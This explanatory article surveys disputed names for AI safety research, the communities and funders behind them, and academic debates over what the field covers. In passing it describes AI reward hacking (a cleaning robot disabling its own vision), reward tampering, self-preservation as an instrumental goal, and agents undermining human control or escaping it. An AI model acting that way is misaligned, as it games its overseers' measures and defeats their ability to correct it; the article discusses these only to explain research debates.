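# Disputed names for AI safety research, and the charges that it is a cult or hype

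## Who the labels refer to

AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Many people use the name more narrowly, for research on catastrophic harm from advanced systems only. Much of that narrower field is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its designers, its users or humanity intend. Researchers dispute whose intentions should count. They also disagree about which name suits their work, and critics have added others, such as "doomer", "cult" and "hype". People apply these labels to employees of AI companies and governments, university teachers, wealthy donors and street protesters, so a label that fits one of them often doesn't fit another.

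### Existential risk and p(doom)

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If AI systems permanently took control, that could be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived. Existential safety is work aimed specifically at existential risk from AI.

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. The journalist Jesse Singal remarks in *Will AI Kill You?* that everyone in the tech world seems to have a different figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gathers some of these figures, partly from a list that the campaign group PauseAI keeps. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is at 0%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the alignment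 researcher Paul Christiano are both at about 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, is close to 100%. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of roughly 10 to 25% and have continued to develop AI.

These numbers mostly aren't comparable, because "doom" has no fixed meaning. In 2023 Christiano gave separate estimates for several outcomes: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future, by any route, in the same ten years. So his p(doom) was either 20% or 46%, depending on what the person asking meant. Estimates also depend on whether they assume that people will try to prevent the outcome. Christiano's figure for a takeover by AI systems that humans build was 15% all things considered, and about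 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. He warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

Low estimates of p(doom) also depend on how the term is defined. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky, gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, defined as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It adds perhaps 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so the same author's p(doom) is around 10% under a broader definition.

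### The groups and their money

The rationalist community grew around Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong, and its members try to think clearly and correct for cognitive biases. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the community's interest in AI to a 1990s mailing list of techno-optimists, where the young Yudkowsky wanted to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible. (Justen discloses working at a journalism center that receives money from Coefficient Giving, a funder that is part of this history.) By 2001 Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes their position.

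Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It first focused on global poverty, but many of its thinkers then took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. This view leads easily to concern that AI could cause human extinction. Extinction would prevent all future human lives, so averting it looks urgent even if its probability is modest.

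Many people belong to both the EA and rationalist movements, but the movements' leading figures have often disagreed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded EA's main funder, Open Philanthropy, sharply criticized Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and became convinced of the risk from AI only later. The two camps still attack each other online.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the couple had given over $4 billion through it and credited itself with jumpstarting AI safety from 2015, though Yudkowsky had published a technical agenda in 2001. Justen counts more than $530 million for AI risk since 2016, roughly an eighth of the total. Much of the rest went to causes such as malaria, lead poisoning, farm animals and housing,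 and many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes the organization has supported.

The AI share is growing quickly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization under Geoffrey Irving. The funder's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as its largest AI safety grant ever. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* includes smaller funders, one of which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and another of which made its first grants in 2026.

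"The safety people" can mean either of these communities or the safety teams inside AI companies, which draw on both but depend on neither for their salaries. Seven senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety. Karnofsky now works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors, though they reportedly moved their stake, worth over $500 million, into a nonprofit in early 2025. According to Justen, people around Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as hypocritical for advancing the technology it warns about, while people around Open Philanthropy tend to see it as a cautious company that must be at the frontier to do research and set standards.

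Academic machine-learning researchers mostly came to the subject a different way. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of that Turing Award, became known for their work on neural networks and began warning publicly about AI after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. LeCun has the same background and thinks the danger is overblown. Zico Kolter chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. When he joined the board, OpenAI cited his work on network architectures, training data and the robustness of models.

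*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 academics and other experts to try to measure how far they belong to the safety field. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The term is basic vocabulary on LessWrong. The sample is small and predates the incidents of 2026, but it is decent evidence that people can share the worry without belonging to the safety field.

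AI ethics researchers study bias, fairness, accountability, privacy and the social harms of AI in use. They include Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, the best known, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute over a research paper in 2020. They have their own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Many distrust AI companies at least as much as Yudkowsky does, for different reasons, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that people suffer now.

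Governments have their own institutes. The American one opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced new leaders for it in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They included Christiano, but also Rob Reich, a political scientist, and Adam Russell, an anthropologist by training. Having worked at an AI company does not guarantee a post at the institute. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department chose Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then gave the post to Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding.

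Campaigners for a pause want governments or companies to stop developing the most advanced systems, at least for a time. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, organized an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause. PauseAI, whose US branch Holly Elmore founded, holds street protests. The crowds are modest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put attendance at a San Francisco march in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple hundred people. They gathered outside the office of Anthropic, where many employees share their fears. The demand has also spread to people with no roots in either movement, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants an immediate pause.

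Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. Prominent accelerationists include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022 with a philosophy drawn loosely from thermodynamics, and has since largely merged into the pro-Trump wing of Silicon Valley. To accelerationists, the differences among the other groups look small. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* recounts that Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" puts "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" on the same list of concerns. This group also overlaps with the others. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group while he worked at the payments firm Stripe. He later founded a political fund with Andreessen and Ben Horowitz that campaigns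 against candidates who favor AI regulation.

Journalists disagree about which groups people belong to. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, which Katie McQue wrote in September 2026, lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, while Singal and Justen both treat him as the founder of the rationalists. NPR distinguishes effective altruists, who generally provide funding, from "safetyists", who do research and campaign. That rule would exclude Yudkowsky from the group NPR puts him in. Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents Dario Amodei as the leading "doomer" inside the industry. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* groups rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists together and coins the term "REL nexus" for them. The term is reasonable for describing a social scene but works badly as a list of who fears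 AI, since it would leave out Hinton.

### What one word can do

A single label can describe a person, pass judgment on them and mark them as a member of a group, all at once. "Effective altruist" can mean someone who chooses causes by evidence and reasoning, or someone who belongs to a particular network of forums, grants and jobs. It is also a term of abuse, more so since Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to the movement, was convicted of fraud in 2023. When a Defense Department post in September 2026 read "Americanism, not effective altruism", its writer was almost certainly not objecting to choosing causes by evidence. "Doomer" is likewise an insult that some people also use to describe themselves. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on the subject, calls himself one and, according to *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, means by it a roughly 50% chance that AI kills everyone within our lifetimes.

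An argument can go wrong when it shifts from one sense of a label to another. For example, a speaker may offer evidence that a researcher once advised a particular foundation, which supports the label as a mark of membership, and then conclude that the researcher cannot be objective. That judgment may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

Christiano has been given several labels during his career. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited two anonymous sources who said that NIST staff had threatened to resign over his expected arrival, fearing that his ties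 to EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The following month, the Commerce Department announced him as "Head of AI Safety", and SiliconANGLE called him an AI "doomer" in the headline of *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024). By September 2026 he was an "AI safety official" in Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

### Three questions to ask of a label

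A label raises three separate questions: whether it describes its target correctly, what people achieve by using it, and whether it has any bearing on the truth of the warnings about AI. Christiano's labels fare differently on each.

"Alignment researcher" describes Paul Christiano correctly, and "head of AI safety" was his job title. "Effective altruist" is well supported as a sign of membership, since he kept a blog called Rational Altruist, and *Paul Christiano*, a 2022 entry in an EA reference work, lists him as a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. "Doomer" depends on the definition. SiliconANGLE's article opens with a 50% prediction of doom, but the words it quotes were about the period shortly after AI reaches human level, and in the same interview he put the chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*,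 Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He is a doomer if the word means anyone who warns of catastrophe, but if it means someone who expects catastrophe, those figures don't make him one, at least for the next three years.

Calling him an "effective altruist" gave opponents of his appointment a reason they could state in a few words, but he was appointed anyway. Two years later the OpenAI Foundation presented much the same outlook as a qualification, praising him for taking seriously the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks.

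None of this settles whether 15% is too high or too low. Christiano argues that automating AI research could speed up progress very sharply, and that training agents to get as much reward as they can may lead them to undermine human control. Either claim could be right or wrong, regardless of what he has blogged about. Singal, who admits to being an EA donor and apologist, concedes that rationalists are polyamorous and long-winded but argues that their oddness isn't enough reason to dismiss their claims. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* is much harsher, calling the popular versions of these philosophies a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, but it also denies that "AI is fine" follows.

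A label can legitimately count in one way. Most people can't check the technical arguments and have to rely on testimony, so it matters where the people testifying got their views. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued along these lines in the *New York Times* in 2026, writing, by Singal's account, that apocalyptic talk from certain AI leaders reflects how rationalists have always spoken about AI and doesn't show that those leaders have seen evidence the rest of us haven't. Singal calls this a silly argument, which seems too quick. If a hundred people learned their alarm from the same forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. But this is a reason to give less weight only to the testimony of people who did learn it there, and it doesn't weaken Hinton's testimony or the records of what AI agents did in the summer of 2026.

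## The names researchers chose for their own work

The first widely used name for this work was "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to AI systems that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and don't harm them. He meant behavior that a person would roughly call friendly, not a copy of human friendship instincts. He ruled out designs that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he expected AI systems to improve far past the human level, where such tricks would fail. The goal went beyond avoiding disaster, and one of his quick summaries of it included eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, gives the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of the opposite.

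Critics outside the institute were already using the plainer term "safe AI". Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, faulted Yudkowsky's institute for overlooking the role of politics in creating it. People at the institute, later MIRI, eventually gave up "Friendly AI" because they wanted a more neutral term. They had meant "Friendly AI" to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct, but it sounded like a search for nice values to load into a machine.

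### "Alignment"

The replacement came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In a November 2014 comment, reproduced on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), he warned that a machine's utility function (the formula it uses to score outcomes) might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". He called this the value alignment problem. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective discourages it. If people care about one of those other variables, the result can be very bad.

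Russell used the term for more than the risk of extinction. In a later answer published by Edge, an online magazine of ideas, he accepted that misaligned machines more capable than humans might end the species. But he also gave a "much more immediate" reason for the research: domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system. A robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. By April 2015, Quanta Magazine was asking him, in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, what he meant by AI "provably aligned" with human values.

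*Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion, traces how the phrase "AI alignment" spread. Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked it up from Russell, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. It became popular in 2018, when Rohin Shah started an alignment newsletter and the Alignment Forum opened. Russell soon switched to "robustly beneficial AI", then "provably beneficial AI", and then "the problem of control". He may not have been the first to write about alignment, since Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" in a 2002 paper that few people cited.

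Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry on a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, gives his reasons for preferring the word. "Alignment" was meant to suggest pointing a rocket, which engineers have to do as well as build it. To him, "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. "AI safety" made the work sound like an optional extra, whereas engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because keeping a bridge from falling down is part of building it.

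### "AI safety" and the charge of dilution

Many machine-learning researchers met the subject as "AI safety", a name that spread from about 2015. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave it a research program. The six authors, who included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

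- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for a tidy office by disabling its own vision, so that it finds no mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask about every object before throwing it away, so it has to behave well with little supervision.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
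- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, gave his own history of the names in two 2026 posts, the second titled *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. He argues that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" to make their concern look legitimate by broadening it to include problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. The broadening partly worked, but it diluted the term, so people who did mean extinction needed narrower names. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

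Amodei and colleagues openly moved the subject away from extinction. They wrote that accidents can be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. They placed MIRI and FHI in a "futurist community" and contrasted that community's more philosophical work with their own empirical approach. Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Their colleagues needed some persuading. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, recalled watching four White House symposia that summer at which researchers repeatedly insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

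This makes the legitimacy motive plausible but doesn't prove it. The authors also had a technical reason, which was that they expected the same problems to matter more as AI became more capable. It's possible to believe that and also to notice that it will go down better with skeptical colleagues. Nor did they invent the name, which they described as a common one in public discussions of accident risk. And their broadening had limits: they listed privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse separately, as related problems. (How far "AI safety" should stretch is still in dispute.)

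The rest of Krueger's account, in which narrower names followed, fits "alignment" only loosely. Russell was writing about value alignment well before *Concrete Problems* appeared, and his version covered household robots, so it was hardly narrower. Krueger dates "alignment" to around the same time as "AI safety". In a reply to *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, Christiano recalls that he had been calling his work "AI control" and switched to "alignment" in 2017 because Bensinger and MIRI suggested it. He doesn't mention dilution. The narrow sense of "AI safety" also survived. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines the field by the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), even though it treats *Concrete Problems*, which supposedly diluted the term, as the landmark paper.

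Krueger's account works much better for "existential safety", which he says people popularized specifically to fight the dilution. He helped popularize it himself by co-writing a 2020 research agenda on "human existential safety" with Andrew Critch. Christiano thinks it reasonable to use both names, with "AI safety" covering any negative impact of AI. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, an academic history, applies the newer name even to work from the 2000s. The weakness of "existential safety" is that many people hear "existential" and think only of extinction.

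Yudkowsky wanted a name whose meaning nobody could stretch, and promoted the joke name "AI notkilleveryoneism". A 2023 article on MIRI's website uses it to describe a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem. Christiano was sympathetic to the name as a label for work on keeping an AI from deliberately killing everyone, but not to Yudkowsky's complaints about how the older terms had drifted. The name suits little beyond that area, since it leaves out a permanent AI takeover that most people survive. It also fits badly for people who worry about misaligned AI but doubt that it would kill literally everyone. It has not caught on widely.

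### What an "aligned" AI is aligned with

Christiano gave a deliberately narrow definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (April 2018). An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A goes to the store for apples because it believes H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, A is still aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Better knowledge would make A a better assistant but no more aligned. By the time he appeared on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, in 2021, Christiano was calling this property "intent alignment".

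Other definitions replace the operator with someone or something else. A team at DeepMind in 2018 wanted agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. The user may not be the operator, as when a company runs a chatbot that a stranger types into. Russell's standard was the values of the human race. MIRI's first definition, as Christiano recalls it, required a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Arbital defines alignment most broadly, as the study of how to develop sufficiently advanced AIs such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world".

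The same act can fit one of these definitions and not another. Suppose a company tells its writing assistant to refuse to help with fraud. A swindler asks it for a letter that will trick pensioners out of their savings. The assistant understands both the rule and the request, and writes the letter skillfully.

| Aligned with | If it writes the letter | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's intent | Not aligned, since the company forbade it | Aligned, if it is trying to follow the company's wishes |
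| The user's intent | Aligned | Not aligned |
| Human values | Not aligned | Aligned, at least on this occasion |
| Good outcomes | Not aligned, if the fraud works | Aligned, if the refusal prevents harm |

(MIRI and Arbital had much more advanced systems in mind, so the last row applies their standard to a weaker one.)

If the swindler runs the model on his own computer, he is both operator and user, and writing the letter counts as aligned under either of the first two definitions. Intent alignment therefore does not protect against an operator with bad intentions. Christiano knew this and deliberately excluded the question of which thing is right, because he thought it less urgent and likely to need different techniques. But *AI alignment topics*, his undated note on what he would fund, defines AI alignment differently, as building systems that "robustly advance human interests", and the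 swindler's model fails that test wherever it runs.

### The case against "alignment"

*AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes replacing "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" would mean getting AI to do what its developer, owner or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean choosing the goals that lead to the best outcomes. A swindler's private model that does what the swindler wants is perfectly aimable, and its only problem is goalcraft. Twitter polls run by the post's author split fairly evenly between the two meanings. The author worries that using one word for both problems makes it easy to overlook how few people work on goalcraft. In the author's view, almost all technical alignment work is on aimability, where a researcher can improve a metric and publish a paper.

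Krueger argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that loose use of the word "alignment" makes AI seem safer than it is. When a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company. Verifying that is a separate problem, which he calls assurance and thinks may be harder. Developers train a model by trial and error instead of programming its goals directly, and they can't easily tell what goals it has learned. Talk of "solving" alignment also suggests a finished state, but every existing system sometimes misbehaves, and nobody knows how aligned is aligned enough. The answer presumably depends on the job. A translation app only has to translate when asked, but if people give an autonomous agent "the keys to the kingdom" and its values differ slightly from theirs, they may not be able to take back control.

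He adds that today's techniques may fail on superintelligent AI, particularly if companies use AI to build it. Even techniques that worked wouldn't determine whose intentions the AI follows, so it might faithfully serve companies that care only about profit, or a small group staging a coup.

These are good reasons to ask what a system is aligned with and how anyone knows, but weaker reasons to drop the word "alignment", since the alternatives can mislead in the same way. A commenter on *Don't Call It AI Alignment*, a post arguing for "AI safety" instead, asked whether anyone would call an AGI safe if it was certain never to conquer humanity but killed thousands of people every year.

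Christiano argues that there has to be a term for the problem of what an AI is trying to do, as distinct from the problem of working out what people should want. He calls Arbital's definition "absolutely terrible", because almost anyone can argue that their own work helps AI produce good outcomes. He also rejects the complaint that AI companies stole the word "alignment". In his view it never meant "AI doesn't kill everyone", and the people now complaining were bad at defining their terms. He counts some ordinary work on chatbots as alignment. Training a model to follow instructions it already understands qualifies, while teaching it to understand them better improves its capability. Defenders of the broad sense reply that good outcomes are the point, and that a precise technical definition can lead researchers to perfect a proxy and forget why they wanted it.

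Other researchers choose a name mainly for how outsiders will understand it. In *Branding*, Steven Byrnes argued for "AGI safety" because engineers, politicians and military leaders already know and like the word "safety", while "alignment" initially means nothing to them. His term also covers work that isn't exactly alignment, such as confining an AI so that it can't affect the outside world. Nate Soares of MIRI preferred "alignment". Writing as So8res (2022), in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, he complained that "safety" makes people think a useless but harmless AI would count as success, or that no risk is ever acceptable. He would call an AGI "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that anyone who could get that far with a really useful system could probably make it much safer. But he noticed that "alignment"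 was losing its meaning too, and expected to need a new word soon.

Large language models did much to change the meaning of "alignment". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate the name of a fruit if a user typed a list of fruits with their translations and left the last translation blank. But it didn't reliably follow plain instructions, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Krueger credits alignment techniques with turning such a model into a product that anyone could use. A problem that most AI researchers had ignored or thought silly very quickly became central to their work, and many began using "alignment" to mean simply getting language models to do what people want.

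"Safety" has again become shorthand for existential safety, and in the United States it has also acquired political connotations that have led some to prefer "AI security". Krueger recalls a researcher telling him recently that they did alignment, not "that crazy safety stuff". This is only one conversation, but the remark would have been odd in 2021, when Krueger described "alignment" in his doctoral thesis as the term more specific to existential risk.

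## What counts as AI safety research

Whether a project counts as AI safety research can affect who funds it, which conferences accept it and whether governments ask the researchers for advice. The broad and narrow senses of "AI safety" give different answers for a great many projects. Consider research meant to prevent five kinds of harm:

- A hiring tool unfairly rejects women.
- A self-driving car hits a pedestrian.
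- A chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon.
- A companion chatbot harms a teenager who confides in it.
- An AI system escapes its developers' control.

Nearly everyone who uses the name "AI safety" would include the escaped system. They disagree about the other cases, probably most sharply about the hiring tool.

### The Safety Conception

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense in *What Is AI Safety?*, calling it the Safety Conception. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so all five cases qualify.

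The definition still excludes a good deal of AI research. A rejected loan applicant may be owed an explanation whether or not it prevents any harm. Holding someone accountable after an AI system has hurt people is mainly a matter of justice. Research on who may legitimately hold power through AI, or on using AI to improve political representation, also has goals other than preventing harm.

Their argument has four premises:

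1. AI safety researchers profess something like the Safety Conception.
2. In practice they often apply a narrower concept.
3. A good concept of the field should explain what its recognized examples have in common, and should help to reduce harm from AI.
4. The Safety Conception does both jobs better than any alternative.

They conclude that researchers and policymakers should start applying the concept they profess. The distinction comes from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who calls the professed concept "manifest" and the applied one "operative". A chess club might profess to admit anyone who loves the game but in practice admit only people with a tournament rating.

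Harding and Kirk-Giannini support the first premise by quoting definitions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about unintended and harmful behavior, the American institute's stated purpose was to understand and mitigate the risks of advanced AI, and Wikipedia's entry mentions accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences.

For the second, they describe two narrower concepts. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. They find it in a 2021 research agenda that emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks", in the introduction to the Alignment Forum, and in the same Wikipedia entry, which adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. The Engineering Conception limits the field to research that uses the techniques of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each is. That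 would exclude philosophical work on whether advanced AI would seek power and proposals to license the largest models.

The second premise is the weakest, because most of the evidence for what researchers apply in practice only shows what they profess. A research agenda can emphasize catastrophic risk without excluding biased hiring tools. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also read "AGI safety", in an essay by the researcher Richard Ngo, as a name for the whole field, when Ngo may have meant a specialty within it. Grant decisions would be better evidence, as would a survey asking researchers to sort cases like the five above.

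*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of anti-Blackness and AI safety, uses a narrow definition of safety that covers risks such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. It does so because that definition governs which risks trigger action under AI companies' own safety frameworks, and it leaves open whether race belongs to safety. The frameworks offer some evidence of how companies define safety in practice. If a framework can delay a release over bioweapons but not over racial bias, the company is applying a narrow definition, even if its website describes a broader one.

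The fourth premise has two parts, one of which concerns what unites the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs, is useful against both small and large harms. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. A definition tied to future catastrophes would therefore exclude much of the work that everyone recognizes as AI safety.

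To consider how each concept would affect efforts to reduce harm, they imagine three research communities, each organized around one of the concepts. In the "Safe Scenario", people rank projects only by how much harm they expect each one to prevent. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", work on present harms automatically ranks lower, and a researcher who experiments on today's models has to argue that the results will carry over to future ones. Two papers could report nearly the same experiments and differ only in whether they include that argument, and the people who make it will mostly be those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception. In the "Engineering Scenario", the community neglects anything that engineers' methods can't address.

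An obvious worry is that research on catastrophes would get less attention in the Safe Scenario. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, it will still come first. (They suspect that it doesn't.)

This reply assumes that people in a broad field would rank projects by merit. The Safe Scenario stipulates that they do, but adopting a definition doesn't make it happen. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. That would tend to pull an undivided field toward present harms, whatever the merits. A narrow field also doesn't leave other harms unattended if another field handles them, just as patients with broken legs are no worse off because oncologists don't treat them. The argument is stronger against the practical effects of a narrow definition, particularly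 when a government consults only one of the two fields and believes it has heard from everyone who knows about harm from AI.

### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) ask how the meaning of "safety" has grown, rather than defending a definition. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual expansion in the meanings of words connected with harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. Its meaning then expanded vertically, to milder behavior, such as one-off or unintentional acts, and horizontally, to new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating someone online.

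Fearnley and Habli measure creep against the concept of safety used in safety science, the discipline behind international standards for industrial and automotive electronics. On its dominant definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Harm to health has traditionally meant death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. How much risk is acceptable varies by industry and is partly a value judgment.

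Compared with this baseline, AI safety has expanded horizontally to include existential risk and systemic injustice, such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy. It has also expanded vertically to include milder effects on mental wellbeing, such as anxiety or compulsive use. Fearnley and Habli think the technology is a major cause of this expansion. A chatbot can make a lonely person emotionally dependent on it, unlike the control system of a nuclear plant. Legislators have responded too, and the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems if they are likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

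Fearnley and Habli class existential risk as creep because the idea also covers the loss of human autonomy and of the capacity to create value and meaning, which safety standards didn't address. But existential risk includes extinction, which is clearly harm to human health. Their reason applies to an AI takeover that most people survive, but not to one that kills most people.

Which topics look like additions to AI safety also depends on the baseline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Someone who starts there will see catastrophe as the original subject and biased hiring tools as the addition. Fearnley and Habli show that the word "safety" now covers far more than engineers meant by it, but this doesn't establish whose use of "AI safety" came first or is best.

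Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the expansion. It encourages people to consider all the ways a system can do harm over its lifetime, and how those harms interact. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Because "safe" could mean many things, a developer has to state which harms the safety case covers, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. The drawbacks are quarrels within the field, an impossible workload and a word that may end up meaning very little. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

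### What a search of the literature found

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh approached the question in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) by reviewing published research. On November 1, 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term connected with some stage of a system's life, from design to removal. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. They then discarded papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

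They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. From most to least common, they were:

1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring, including models that nobody can interpret
3. misspecified systems, whose designers misunderstood what was required
4. lack of control, including goals that conflict with human preferences
5. unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
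6. adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts inputs to fool a model
7. conditions that change after training
8. undesirable behavior, such as a system tampering with its own reward

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk belong to the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the long tradition of making technology safe, as in aviation or medicine, and that existential risk is one part of it. They give three practical reasons against limiting the term to existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt existential risk resist safety measures in general.

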